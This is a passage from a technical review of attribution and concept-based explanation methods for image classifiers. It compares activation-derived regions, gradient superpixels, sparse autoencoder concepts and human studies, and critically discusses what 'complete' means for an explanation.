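Activation regions can overlap, because two patterns may both be strong at the same location. Cafagna and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.77% of the pixels across 1,000 pictures. They then removed it by assigning the shared pixels to one of the two regions at random. Most explanations stayed similar, but the heatmap for "drinking" changed visibly in one example, which they describe as cherry-picked. They conclude that the overlap is harmless and that removing it damages the meaning of the regions.

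Assigning the overlap between two regions to only one of them can change the explanation greatly, even when the regions look almost the same as before and keep their meaning. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever a small strip of the picture is visible and 0 otherwise, and the strip belongs to both region A and region B. Showing either region reveals the strip, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If we assign the strip to A alone, A's value becomes 1 and B's becomes 0.

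A small average overlap doesn't rule this out. A strip covering 0.77% of the picture would be 15% of a region that covers 5% of the picture, and it could contain the part the model relies on. The comparison suggests that the overlap is probably harmless for most pictures. But the "drinking" example shows that scores can depend on a threshold that moves a few pixels from one region to another. Without a faithfulness test, there is no reason to prefer the overlapping version.

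Activation regions also vary in size, and a large region might score highly just because hiding it removes more of the picture. To check this, Cafagna and colleagues divided each score by the share of the picture its region covers and compared the rankings before and after. The similarity between the two rankings never fell below 0.9 in 100 explanations, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings.

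They take this as evidence that size hardly affects the scores, but the test can't show that. For example, three regions covering 10%, 12% and 14% of a picture might score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The scores rise with size, yet dividing them by size gives 1, 2.5 and 4.3, which leaves the order unchanged. The test does show that ranking regions by score per pixel would give nearly the same list as ranking them by score.

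The regions don't always match objects either. In the picture of the person drinking, three of the ten patterns corresponded to the face, the glass and the shirt. Several others followed the edges and corners of the frame, and similar regions appeared whatever the picture showed. Cafagna and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks encode position as well as content. Padding may also contribute, because these networks usually surround the picture with zeros, which changes their responses near the border. A viewer may therefore get a score for "the left edge and two corners", which is hard to interpret even if it is correct.

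### Neuro-Activated Superpixels

DFF uses one layer, but *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) combines several, because early layers respond to edges and late layers to objects. Its method, Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS), enlarges the activations of each chosen layer to a common size and rescales the vector at each location to length 1. It then divides each vector by one more than the layer's number of channels, joins the vectors from all layers, and groups the locations by k-means. The groups cover the whole image without overlapping.

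The division gives the earlier layers more influence. In the standard setting for ResNet18, the three layers have 128, 256 and 512 channels, so the first can contribute up to 16 times as much as the last to the squared distance between two locations. That helps the regions follow visible edges but weakens the claim that they reflect the network's high-level concepts.

In one example, a person stands beside a car, and the classifier was trained on ten categories that don't include people. When its activations were divided into five groups, the person fell in the same region as the wheels. SLIC and Felzenszwalb gave parts of the person separate superpixels. Boubekki and colleagues argue that the person is irrelevant to this classifier, so separate units for her could mislead a viewer. The argument is plausible, but the person gets her own region with ten groups, and k-means can return different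 regions each time it runs.

Grouping activations from all the training pictures of birds produced one group that contained heads, tails, eyes and a watermark. The network apparently represents the watermark much like parts of a bird. But a single unit made from the whole group couldn't reveal whether the network relies on the watermark. NAS treats each connected piece of a group as a separate superpixel, which avoids the problem as long as the watermark doesn't touch the bird parts.

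To test the regions, Boubekki and colleagues took heatmaps from existing methods and replaced each pixel's score with the average over its region. They then drew a box around the highlighted area and compared that box with one around the bird in the photograph. The table shows, for ResNet18, the percentage of photographs in which the two boxes overlapped by at least 70%.

| Attribution method | Original heatmap | Averaged over SLIC | Averaged over NAS |
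|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9.9 | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| LRP | 24.0 | 12.5 | 33.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 9.9 | 11.0 | 31.0 |
| RISE | 5.7 | 5.8 | 12.7 |
| XRAI | 6.0 | 6.2 | 11.3 |

(LRP passes the output's score backwards through the network, Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM, and XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients scores over superpixels.)

NAS did better than SLIC in every row. With LRP on VGG16, it lowered the original heatmaps' result by 8.2 points, from 44.9, although the paper says that NAS improves on the original heatmaps for all methods and networks. At the easier threshold of 30% overlap, NAS also lowered the result for three of the five methods on ResNet18. These results are good evidence that NAS regions follow birds more closely than SLIC superpixels do, but they aren't evidence of faithfulness.

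A second test hid the least important areas first and measured how long the network's output stayed high. NAS had no consistent advantage in this test. Averaging LRP over regions raised its score from 25.1 to 61.3 with NAS and to 69.3 with SLIC. Integrated Gradients scored 47.7 originally, 46.9 with NAS and 42.1 with SLIC.

Boubekki and colleagues question the test. When they searched for a deletion order that would maximise the score, the order they found for one picture hid the bird first, yet the network still recognised it from the shape of the hole. The criticism is fair, so neither test shows whether activation regions give more faithful attributions than colour-based regions do.

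### Superpixels made from gradients

A more direct test comes from *SWAG*, a 2021 paper in which Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues changed how SLIC draws its boundaries. They first compute a gradient for every pixel, which estimates how strongly that pixel affects the score for the chosen label. Then they add the difference in gradient, $d_g$, to SLIC's differences in colour and position:

$$D = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2}.$$

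Each difference has a weight $w$, and a larger weight makes the difference count less. A second version ignores colour. Unlike DFF regions, these superpixels depend on the label, so "dog" and "lawn" can produce different boundaries in the same photograph.

SWAG scores each superpixel by its average gradient, which takes a fraction of a second. Hartley and colleagues also ran LIME with 50 superpixels of each kind, which is more useful for comparing units because the scoring rule and the requested number of units stayed the same. The first two columns of results show the deletion scores on ImageNet.

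The other two columns come from a test of SWAG's own scores on photographs of birds and dogs. This test removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training pictures as well and retrains the network, to keep unnatural-looking pictures from distorting the result. If accuracy still falls, the removed pixels contained information that the network couldn't easily replace. Lower numbers are better throughout.

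| Superpixels made from | LIME, VGG16 | LIME, ResNet50 | Retraining, birds | Retraining, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.107 | 0.126 | 0.173 | 0.320 |
| Colour and gradient | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.172 | 0.319 |
| Gradient only | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.324 |

Gradient-only superpixels improved LIME's deletion score by more than a fifth on both networks, but they came last by a small margin in the retraining test.

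The per-pixel gradients show the same contrast more strongly. They beat every region-based method on deletion, but in the retraining test on dogs they did worse than a map that scores pixels by their distance from the centre of the picture. Gradients seem to find pixels whose removal disrupts this particular network, even when the same information is available elsewhere. That is still relevant to explaining this network. Retraining produces a different one, which may learn to use other features, so the two tests measure different things. The LIME result is therefore the best evidence here that units based on the explained network can improve an attribution, although it covers only deletion, and insertion could have given a different result.

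### Transformers and object detectors

Vision transformers have no activation maps in the usual sense. The closest substitute is a grid of their tokens, arranged to match the image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a transformer that divides a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into 196 squares. It drops the "class token", which gathers information for the final prediction, and arranges the other tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists several other candidates, including attention weights and the outputs of different parts of each layer. These capture different information, so the choice among them can change the regions.

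Cafagna and colleagues factorised the tokens and used the resulting patterns to group squares into regions. These regions were coarser than those from a convolutional network, which they attribute to the transformer's division of the image into squares. That may not fully explain the difference, because the transformer's 14 by 14 grid is as fine as the last convolutional layer of VGG and finer than that of ResNet50, which has 7 by 7 locations. Interpolation also smooths the outlines of the convolutional heatmaps, while the transformer regions are made of whole squares.

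Transformer activations can also be negative, which NMF doesn't allow. Cafagna and colleagues rescale them to between 0 and 1, but this turns values of −1, 0 and 1 in a channel into 0, 0.5 and 1, so an activation of 0 looks like a medium-strength response. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) avoids this with semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in the patterns but not in their strengths.

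A harder problem is that transformers move information around the picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied features that a second network extracted from a transformer's activations. One feature, which they labelled "despair", was strongest on a patch of background floor, but the evidence for it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They inspected 100 features per layer by hand, and in layer 22 about 14% were strongest away from their evidence. Such features were rare before layer 9, so regions taken from earlier layers may match the location of the evidence better.

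*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports a related failure. Its method reconstructed a transformer's activations well, but the heatmaps were poorly localised. Deleting the patterns from the tokens barely changed the output, partly because the class token still held information from the unaltered picture. Cafagna and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem by hiding pixels before the model runs. If a region is in the wrong place, its score still measures the effect of hiding those pixels, but the region no longer corresponds to the feature that defined it.

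*PaCa-ViT* (2022) builds the grouping into the transformer, which learns to assign its squares to clusters and uses those clusters to compute its prediction. The drawback is that the method can't be used on an existing network, so an engineer has to train a new one from the start.

Faster R-CNN, an object detector that many captioning models use to process images, was the least suitable for DFF. It represents a picture as a list of overlapping boxes. When Cafagna and colleagues factorised these, the groups made sense, for example "collar", "man", "neck" and "sleeve", but the boxes covered so much of the picture that one unit could include most of it.

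For such models they suggest STEGO, a segmentation network that learns to outline objects without labelled examples. It works with any captioning model and gave finer outlines than DFF in their example, a picture captioned "riding a dirt bike". It usually returns fewer than ten regions, and the user can't choose the number. The regions also come from an outside network, so they don't show how the model being explained represents the picture.

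Kang and colleagues make the same tradeoff in a recent method for models that reason at length about images. They group image tokens into 16 to 128 regions using features from DINOv3, a separate vision transformer. To hide a region, they block the model's attention to its tokens, so they don't need a masking value. Running the model again for every region would be too slow, so they train a linear formula that uses the attention weights to predict the effect of hiding each region.

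The predictions ranked regions more accurately with DINOv3 regions than with random rectangles or evenly spaced cells. The number of regions adapted to each picture for DINOv3 but was fixed for the others, so region shape may not explain the whole difference. The ranking measure also calls for caution, because random scores got about 0.3 on it instead of the average of zero expected from a rank correlation.

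## Whether units should follow the model or the viewer

The argument for activation regions starts from the premise that an explanation should describe what the model uses. The model's internal features show which parts of a picture it groups together, so units drawn from those features describe the model better than units imposed from outside. Cafagna and colleagues argue along these lines.

Few people would reject the first premise, but it concerns the scores more than the units. A KernelSHAP score measures a real effect on the model's output, no matter who drew the unit's outline. If the dog's head gets 0.55, that score describes the network's behavior even if nothing inside the network corresponds to a head. Units defined outside the model can still mislead by mixing things the model treats differently, like the square that held both a watermark and grass, so the argument for learned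 units holds only if they mix such things less.

The second premise is weaker, because parts of a picture can have similar activations without playing the same role in the decision. In the earlier layer with four locations, the top half of the picture had the pattern (2, 0, 1) and the bottom half had (0, 1, 0). If the network averages each channel over the picture and then computes the score for "dog" with weights of 1, 0 and 2, the bottom half gets its own region but contributes nothing to "dog". K-means can also make the opposite error. It would probably group two locations with activations (10, 0) and (10, 1), even though only the second location contributes to a label with weights 0 and 5. A scoring step such as KernelSHAP corrects the first error by giving the region a score of zero, but it can't correct the second because it scores the two locations together.

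Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, compared maps of where a pattern was active in a ResNet50 with maps of where it raised the class score, and found an average correlation of 0.45. They present this as passing a sanity check, but a correlation of 0.45 means one map accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) broke both activations and contributions down into recurring patterns, and found that the contribution patterns were sparser than the activation patterns throughout the network. This would be expected if much of what a network represents has no effect on a particular answer.

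### The case for outside units

An explanation is meant for a viewer, so a faithful score is of little use if the viewer can't tell what the unit is, as with Cafagna and colleagues' regions along the edges of the frame.

Outside units also make it possible to compare models. Suppose an engineer is choosing between two dog classifiers and uses head, body and grass as the units for both. If the grass scores 0.05 in one and 0.40 in the other, the first is probably the safer choice. With activation regions, each classifier would have its own units, and one might have no region for the grass.

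The main objection to readable units is that forcing concepts to be interpretable may, as Vielhaben and colleagues warn, "make the model appear more interpretable than it actually is". An experiment by Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, shows how this could happen. For each of 100 classes, they pasted image fragments that were important to the network InceptionV3 at random places on a blank background. In 20 of the classes, including zebras, the network correctly classified more than 80% of these pictures. It could therefore identify a zebra from scattered patches of stripes, without legs or a head. An object mask around a real zebra would also get a high score, but a viewer would probably conclude that the network recognises the animal's shape.

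Object masks can also miss cues that aren't objects, such as a sepia tint or the printed codes on the scanned documents. An engineer searching for an unknown shortcut therefore has good reason to distrust them. An engineer comparing two models on a known question, however, needs the same units for both.

### Concept directions

The best argument for learned features is that concept directions can separate a dog's fur from its outline, which an object mask can't. The network can represent fur and outline as different mixtures of channels that are active at the same location, so each can get its own score. Directions also carry over from one image to another. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that heatmaps don't break a network's representation into features that one can follow across images and classes.

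In MCD, a direction's contribution score is its average strength over the picture multiplied by the amount one unit of it adds to the class score. In the four-location example, the pattern (2, 0, 1) has strengths of 1 and 2 in the top half, which average 0.75 over all four locations. The pattern (0, 1, 0) has strengths of 3 and 1 in the bottom half, which average 1. Suppose the weights for "dog" are now 1, −0.5 and 2. One unit of the first pattern then adds 4 to the dog score, and one unit of the second adds −0.5. Their contributions are 0.75 × 4 = 3 and 1 × −0.5 = −0.5, for a total of 2.5.

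In general, if $a$ is the vector of averaged activations, $a_l$ the part of it that belongs to concept $l$, and $w$ the weights for a class, then

$$\text{class score} = a \cdot w + b = \sum_l a_l \cdot w + b ,$$

where $b$ is a constant. The contributions add up exactly, apart from $b$, without any masking. Skipping the averaging gives a heatmap. The first pattern contributes 4 at the top left and 8 at the top right, and these average 3 over the four locations.

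Vielhaben and colleagues let each concept span several directions, because a single direction may capture only part of a concept. They group activations from many pictures, find the main directions within each group, and put the rest in a remainder. For one photograph of a police van, the two concepts that contributed most seemed to correspond to windows and livery. Only the remainder, which was mostly background, counted against the label.

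The exact sum guarantees less than it appears to, because it holds whichever parts one chooses, just as additive completeness holds for any choice of image areas. The formula also requires a layer followed only by averaging and a weighted sum, which in practice means the last layer.

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) show in *CE-FAM* that one concept can match several channels and that the best match changes from picture to picture. Instead of taking the simpler approach of treating each channel as a concept, they train a small branch of the network to imitate CLIP, a model that links images with text, so that a user can ask about any phrase. The method locates a concept's region with a weighted sum of activation maps, and measures the concept's contribution by the drop in the class score as it neutralises the channels behind the concept one by one. The regions are still rough. For ResNet50, on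 average only 15% of a map's total strength fell inside the area that people had marked for the concept.

### ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues developed ACE (automated concept-based explanation) to find concepts without asking anyone to name them first. It works on one class at a time:

1. Take 50 photographs of the class and use SLIC to cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures.
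2. Resize each segment to the network's input size and record the activations it produces.
3. Group segments with similar activations by k-means, and discard those far from the centre of their group. Each group is a concept.
4. Compute the share of the class's photographs in which a small step in the concept's direction raises the class score. This is the TCAV score, named after an earlier method that needed hand-picked examples of each concept.

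ACE is a compromise because it segments images by colour, then uses the network to group the segments. It can reveal surprising cues. For basketball pictures, the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48.

People found ACE's concepts coherent. When 30 participants picked the odd image out of six, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts labelled by hand. When participants described a concept in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym.

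The importance scores are less convincing. TCAV measures how often a concept raises the class score but ignores by how much. A concept that adds 0.001 to the class score in every photograph gets a 1, while one that adds 0.5 in nine out of ten photographs gets 0.9. Vielhaben and colleagues also object that the segments may not correspond to anything the network represents, and that resizing and padding distort them.

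### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) replaced the segments with rectangular crops, which leave no space to fill around an irregular shape. Modern networks are also often trained on crops. CRAFT collects the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, and averages the activations within each crop. It then applies non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind DFF. Each resulting pattern is a concept, and the crops where it is strongest show a viewer what it looks like.

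In one example, a ResNet50 labelled an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed where the evidence was but didn't explain the mistake. CRAFT's two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling snow.

Late layers tend to blend concepts. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. This raised accuracy at spotting the odd one out from 61% to 67% among 37 laypeople and from 70% to 75% among 36 machine-learning experts, although the second difference could be due to chance.

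To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the strength of each concept by a random number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. The total Sobol index is the share of the variation in $Y$ that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers are held fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid m_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} .$$

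Here $m_{\sim i}$ stands for every multiplier except $m_i$. Unlike MCD's sum, this index works at any layer and includes joint effects between concepts. But it has no sign. In the example with contributions of 3 and −0.5, the indices are 0.97 and 0.03, which don't show that the second concept counts against "dog".

CRAFT locates the concept in a separate step, by running an ordinary attribution method, such as Grad-CAM, on the concept's strength instead of the class score. The resulting map shows which pixels made the network detect dirt, but not how much they contributed to "shovel".

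Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a network's answers. Participants studied pictures with the network's predictions and explanations, then guessed what it would predict for new pictures. The table shows their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations, so 1 means no benefit.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
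| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without location maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On the first task, which involved a biased classifier, CRAFT raised accuracy from 62% to 94%. On the leaf task, its lead over a plain gradient map was tiny. On the fox task, people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanations. ACE also did worse than Grad-CAM on all three tasks, so using concepts isn't enough to make an explanation more useful than a heatmap.

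### Sparse autoencoders

Recent work often uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts. This is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and to rebuild the activations from that list. Each position in the list has its own direction, which ideally corresponds to one concept. Factorisation usually gives a few dozen patterns at most, but an autoencoder can give thousands.

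In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8,192 concepts on CLIP's features for small image patches, with about 12 concepts active per patch. A concept's heatmap shows its strength in each patch. A simple classifier on top of the concepts gives each one a percentage contribution, and CLIP's text features provide the concept names.

Because this classifier's only inputs are the concepts, its explanations can't describe features it doesn't use. But it is a new classifier, so its explanations don't necessarily apply to the one an engineer already has. It reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a similar classifier using the original features.

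Wittenmayer and colleagues had five people rate each of about 1,000 concepts by looking at the images and areas where the concept was most active. The raters judged more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent. People still have to choose the number of concepts. Dictionaries with more concepts gave more accurate classification, but their concepts marked less consistent content from image to image.

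The features can also be scattered. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), standard autoencoders treat each patch as independent of its neighbours, so a concept can appear as disconnected specks. A version that accounts for neighbouring patches recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data, and gave more compact regions on a real vision model. It reconstructs fine detail less accurately, which the paper accepts because it assumes that concepts don't lie in fine detail, but that assumption is risky for a classifier that relies on texture.

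### HU-MCD

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, try to satisfy both sides. Their method, HU-MCD, takes its segments from SAM so that people can recognise them, but uses the network's own representation to group and score them. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Run SAM on 400 photographs and keep the finest segments that cover at least 1% of the picture.
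2. Pass each segment through the network alone, and record its activations in the last layer.
3. Group the segments by subspace clustering, which looks for groups whose activations are mixtures of the same few directions. The number of groups is the average number of segments per picture.
4. Find the main directions in each group, and compute contributions with MCD's formula.

In step 2, the network must process a segment, such as a tyre, without the rest of the car. HU-MCD sends the segment's outline through the network along with the picture, and at each layer it discards values that depend only on pixels outside the outline. ACE instead pads and resizes the segment.

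Masking is difficult at the border of a segment, where a filter covers both visible and hidden pixels. An earlier version of the technique padded the border with the average of nearby visible pixels, but this can wipe out the shape of a small segment such as a tyre. Grobrügge and colleagues let the first layer process the unmasked picture and start masking after it. In ResNet50, the first layer's filters are 7 pixels wide, so they take in a thin band around the segment. For a large background segment, that band could reveal the outline of the object in front of it. HU-MCD therefore shrinks any segment that covers more than a quarter of the picture.

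Grobrügge and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting or inserting concepts in order of importance and tracking a ResNet50's accuracy on 500 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. HU-MCD beat ACE and MCD on deletion. On insertion, it did about as well as MCD or better, and ACE did little better than a random order. Vielhaben and colleagues had noted that the deletion test favours concepts that cover a whole object, so SAM's outlines may have helped HU-MCD, as they probably helped DSEG-LIME.

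The human study had 41 participants, recruited online. Each saw 15 test pictures, five per method, with one concept highlighted in each picture. Next to the picture were five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by its most typical examples, and the participant chose the one that matched the highlighted concept. Participants also marked which candidates they recognised and described those in one or two words.

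| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Every difference between HU-MCD and the other two methods was statistically significant. MCD draws its concepts entirely from the network, and people had the most trouble telling these concepts apart. People recognised half of them, but many looked alike.

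This is the clearest evidence that units taken purely from a model can be hard to interpret, though the comparison may exaggerate the problem. Grobrügge and colleagues made MCD produce at least five concepts per class, which could have split some concepts into near-duplicates. MCD's concepts also appear as blocky heatmaps, while HU-MCD shows clean cut-outs that are easier to match by eye. Participants could choose up to three candidates, so the 20% that the paper treats as chance applies only to people who chose one. All three methods used the same rule, so it doesn't explain the gap.

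The study measured whether people can recognise and match concepts. Unlike the study of CRAFT, it didn't test whether they understood the network any better.

HU-MCD found a possible shortcut even with SAM's segments. One of its concepts for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs. SAM can outline a hand, but HU-MCD, like DSEG-LIME, would discard a segment as small as the watermark in the earlier example. Grobrügge and colleagues also acknowledge that segmentation and clustering errors can produce incoherent concepts, and that they tested only ten classes.

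### Named concepts

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards the viewer by starting from words. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a version of SAM that accepts text searches the photographs for them. ConEx then builds a direction for each attribute by subtracting the average activations of other segments from those of the matching ones. To measure a concept's contribution, it blanks out the area where the concept is active and calculates the relative drop in the class probability.

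ConEx keeps only attributes that appear in at least 15% of the class's photographs and pass a test of how well the segments cover the object. Elisha and colleagues suggest that human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of background artefacts on explanations. But if the network relies on the background, leaving it out hides the problem an engineer most needs to find, and Vielhaben and colleagues warned about this kind of flattering explanation. For example, the filter might remove human hands from explanations of the tailed frog class even if the network relies on them.

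ConEx repeated the matching study with 58 people and reported 72.1% correct, compared with 58.5% for ACE and 34.3% for MCD. These figures need checking. Each person gave five answers per method, making 290 in total, but neither 58.5% nor 34.3% corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 290. ConEx also had more participants than the HU-MCD study and found twice as wide a gap between ACE and MCD, yet the reported p-values are almost the same (0.028 and 0.029).

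A deeper problem with named concepts is that their directions may reflect the example photographs as much as the network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) computed directions for 32 concepts in the same network, using two labelled collections of photographs. The two directions for the same concept had an average similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The explanation of the label "hockey arena" used concepts such as a grandstand and an ice rink with one collection, and a plaything and a road with the other.

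The concepts can also be harder to recognise than the label they are supposed to explain. One method explained the label "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a simple classifier learned each of these less well than "bathroom", which casts doubt on the idea that the network recognises them first and then infers the room.

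### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how much viewers can handle, using 125 online participants. Some saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present. The explanation gave each concept a weight for each of four possible labels, so the participants' marks determined which label scored highest. Others saw ten example pictures for each label instead of concepts, and used them to choose a label.

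| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct label | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more of the concepts that were present. Label accuracy hardly changed and was only slightly higher than with example pictures, which took less time.

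When asked to trade simplicity against correctness, 28% of participants preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32 and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32. This limit is based mainly on these preferences, since the study didn't test performance with more than 32 concepts. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and the researchers note that an engineer debugging a model might accept a longer list.

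*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) adopts a strict limit of 32 concepts and reports that most of its explanations need 8 or fewer. It also says that people were most accurate with 8 concepts. However, accuracy with 8 was less than two percentage points higher than with 16 or 32, while individual participants' scores varied by more than 20, so the data don't show that 8 is best.

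The limit applies to the concepts a viewer sees, and a model can have many more. No viewer could take in all of Wittenmayer and colleagues' 8,192 concepts, but their example explanation shows heatmaps for only the three that contribute most. Such a short list is easy to read, but it can still mislead if hundreds of small contributions outside it together determine the label.

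## What "complete" and "satisfying" mean for an explanation

An explanation that shows three of a model's 8,192 concepts leaves a lot out, but it isn't obvious what a complete one would include. Researchers use "complete" for at least four properties, and an explanation can have one without the others.

| Property | Condition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Additive completeness | The scores sum to the model's output minus its output with everything masked | Add up the scores |
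| Output completeness | The highlighted area alone preserves the prediction, or removing it destroys the prediction | Run the model on the highlighted area, or on everything else |
| Completeness of a concept set | The concepts contain the information the model needs to answer correctly | Rebuild the model's activations from the concepts and measure its accuracy |
| Judged completeness | A viewer thinks the highlighted areas cover everything relevant | Ask the viewer |

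### Adding up to the output

Additive completeness, which Shapley values have by design, rules out some errors, such as double counting. (Some papers call it "efficiency" or "conservation".)

However, completeness doesn't require any detail. If the whole dog photograph is a single unit, that unit scores 0.9. The sum is exactly right, but the viewer learns nothing about where the evidence is.

Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, point out that anyone can rescale a poor heatmap until its scores have the correct sum, even a flat map with the same score everywhere. Grad-CAM and other respected methods lack additive completeness but do well on tests of faithfulness. The researchers conclude that additive completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

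### Soft local completeness

Their alternative applies the same requirement to many parts of the picture. For any mask $m$, the scores of the visible pixels should add up to the model's response to the masked picture. The completeness gap measures how far off they are:

$$\text{gap}(m) = \bigl[f(x^m) - f(b)\bigr] - \sum_{i \text{ visible}} a_i ,$$

where $x^m$ is the masked picture, $b$ is an all-black picture and $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$.

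In the paper's example, a model outputs 0.8 for a photograph of an owl and for three masked versions of it. Only a central stripe containing the owl is visible in all four images. If the attribution map gives the stripe the full 0.8 and everything else zero, the visible attributions add up to the model's output in every image, so all four gaps are zero. A flat map, which spreads the 0.8 evenly, would have the right total for the full photograph but too little for each masked one.

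The dog example shows why the requirement has to be "soft". The last three columns give the sum of the visible units' scores under three attributions.

| Visible units | Model's output | Flat map | Shapley values | Smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| G | 0 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| H, B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| H, G | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
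| B, G | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| H, B, G | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Additive completeness concerns only the bottom row, which the flat map matches exactly. In the other rows the flat map is off by as much as 0.3, while the Shapley values are never off by more than 0.1 in any row. No attribution can match every row, because the single units would need scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.7 instead of 0.9.

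The method, SLOC, therefore seeks the best compromise by adjusting the heatmap over 500 steps to minimise the average of the squared gaps, each divided by the number of visible pixels. Two penalties favour smooth maps with few high scores. The last column shows the result without the penalties and with three units of equal size. Its total is only 0.80, which sacrifices exact additive completeness for a better fit to the parts.

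SLOC uses the same kind of regression as LIME and KernelSHAP, but with added penalties and different weights. KernelSHAP forces the gap for the full image to be zero, whereas SLOC treats it as one gap among many.

On ImageNet photographs and the network DenseNet201, SLOC's insertion score minus its deletion score was 51.4 points, compared with 46.7 for the best of 12 other methods. This is a strong result, but the test may favor SLOC, because SLOC fits its scores to outputs on masked pictures and the test measures the same kind of output. The lead was smaller on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds whose body parts researchers can remove without producing unfamiliar images. On ResNet50, SLOC scored 0.78 and the next best method scored 0.73. On a vision transformer, the scores were 0.88 and 0.87.

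### Keeping or removing the highlighted area

Output completeness concerns the model's prediction rather than the sum of the attributions. Suppose the model predicts "dog" whenever its score is above 0.4. The head alone gives a score of 0.5, so keeping only the head preserves the prediction. Without the head the score is 0.3, so removing it changes the prediction. A heatmap showing only the head would pass both checks and be complete in this sense, but it would leave out the body's contribution, since the head's Shapley value is only 0.55 of the 0.9 to be explained.

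The two checks can also give different results. If a photograph shows two dogs, keeping only one preserves the answer, but removing that dog doesn't destroy it because the other is still there. The reverse happens with the model that needs parts a, b and c, where removing a destroys the prediction but keeping only a doesn't preserve it.

Larger areas pass more easily, so some methods search for a small area. Weiss Haddad and colleagues describe one method that masks the smallest region that changes the prediction, and another that masks as much of the image as possible while keeping the prediction the same.

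### Completeness of a concept set

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that a method such as ACE could return ten concepts with high importance scores that together still explain very little. Their completeness score measures how much of the model's accuracy the concepts can recover:

1. Measure how strongly each concept is present in each part of the picture, and set weak values to zero.
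2. Train a small network to rebuild a layer's activations from these values alone.
3. Pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the model and measure its accuracy.

The score is then

$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}} .$$

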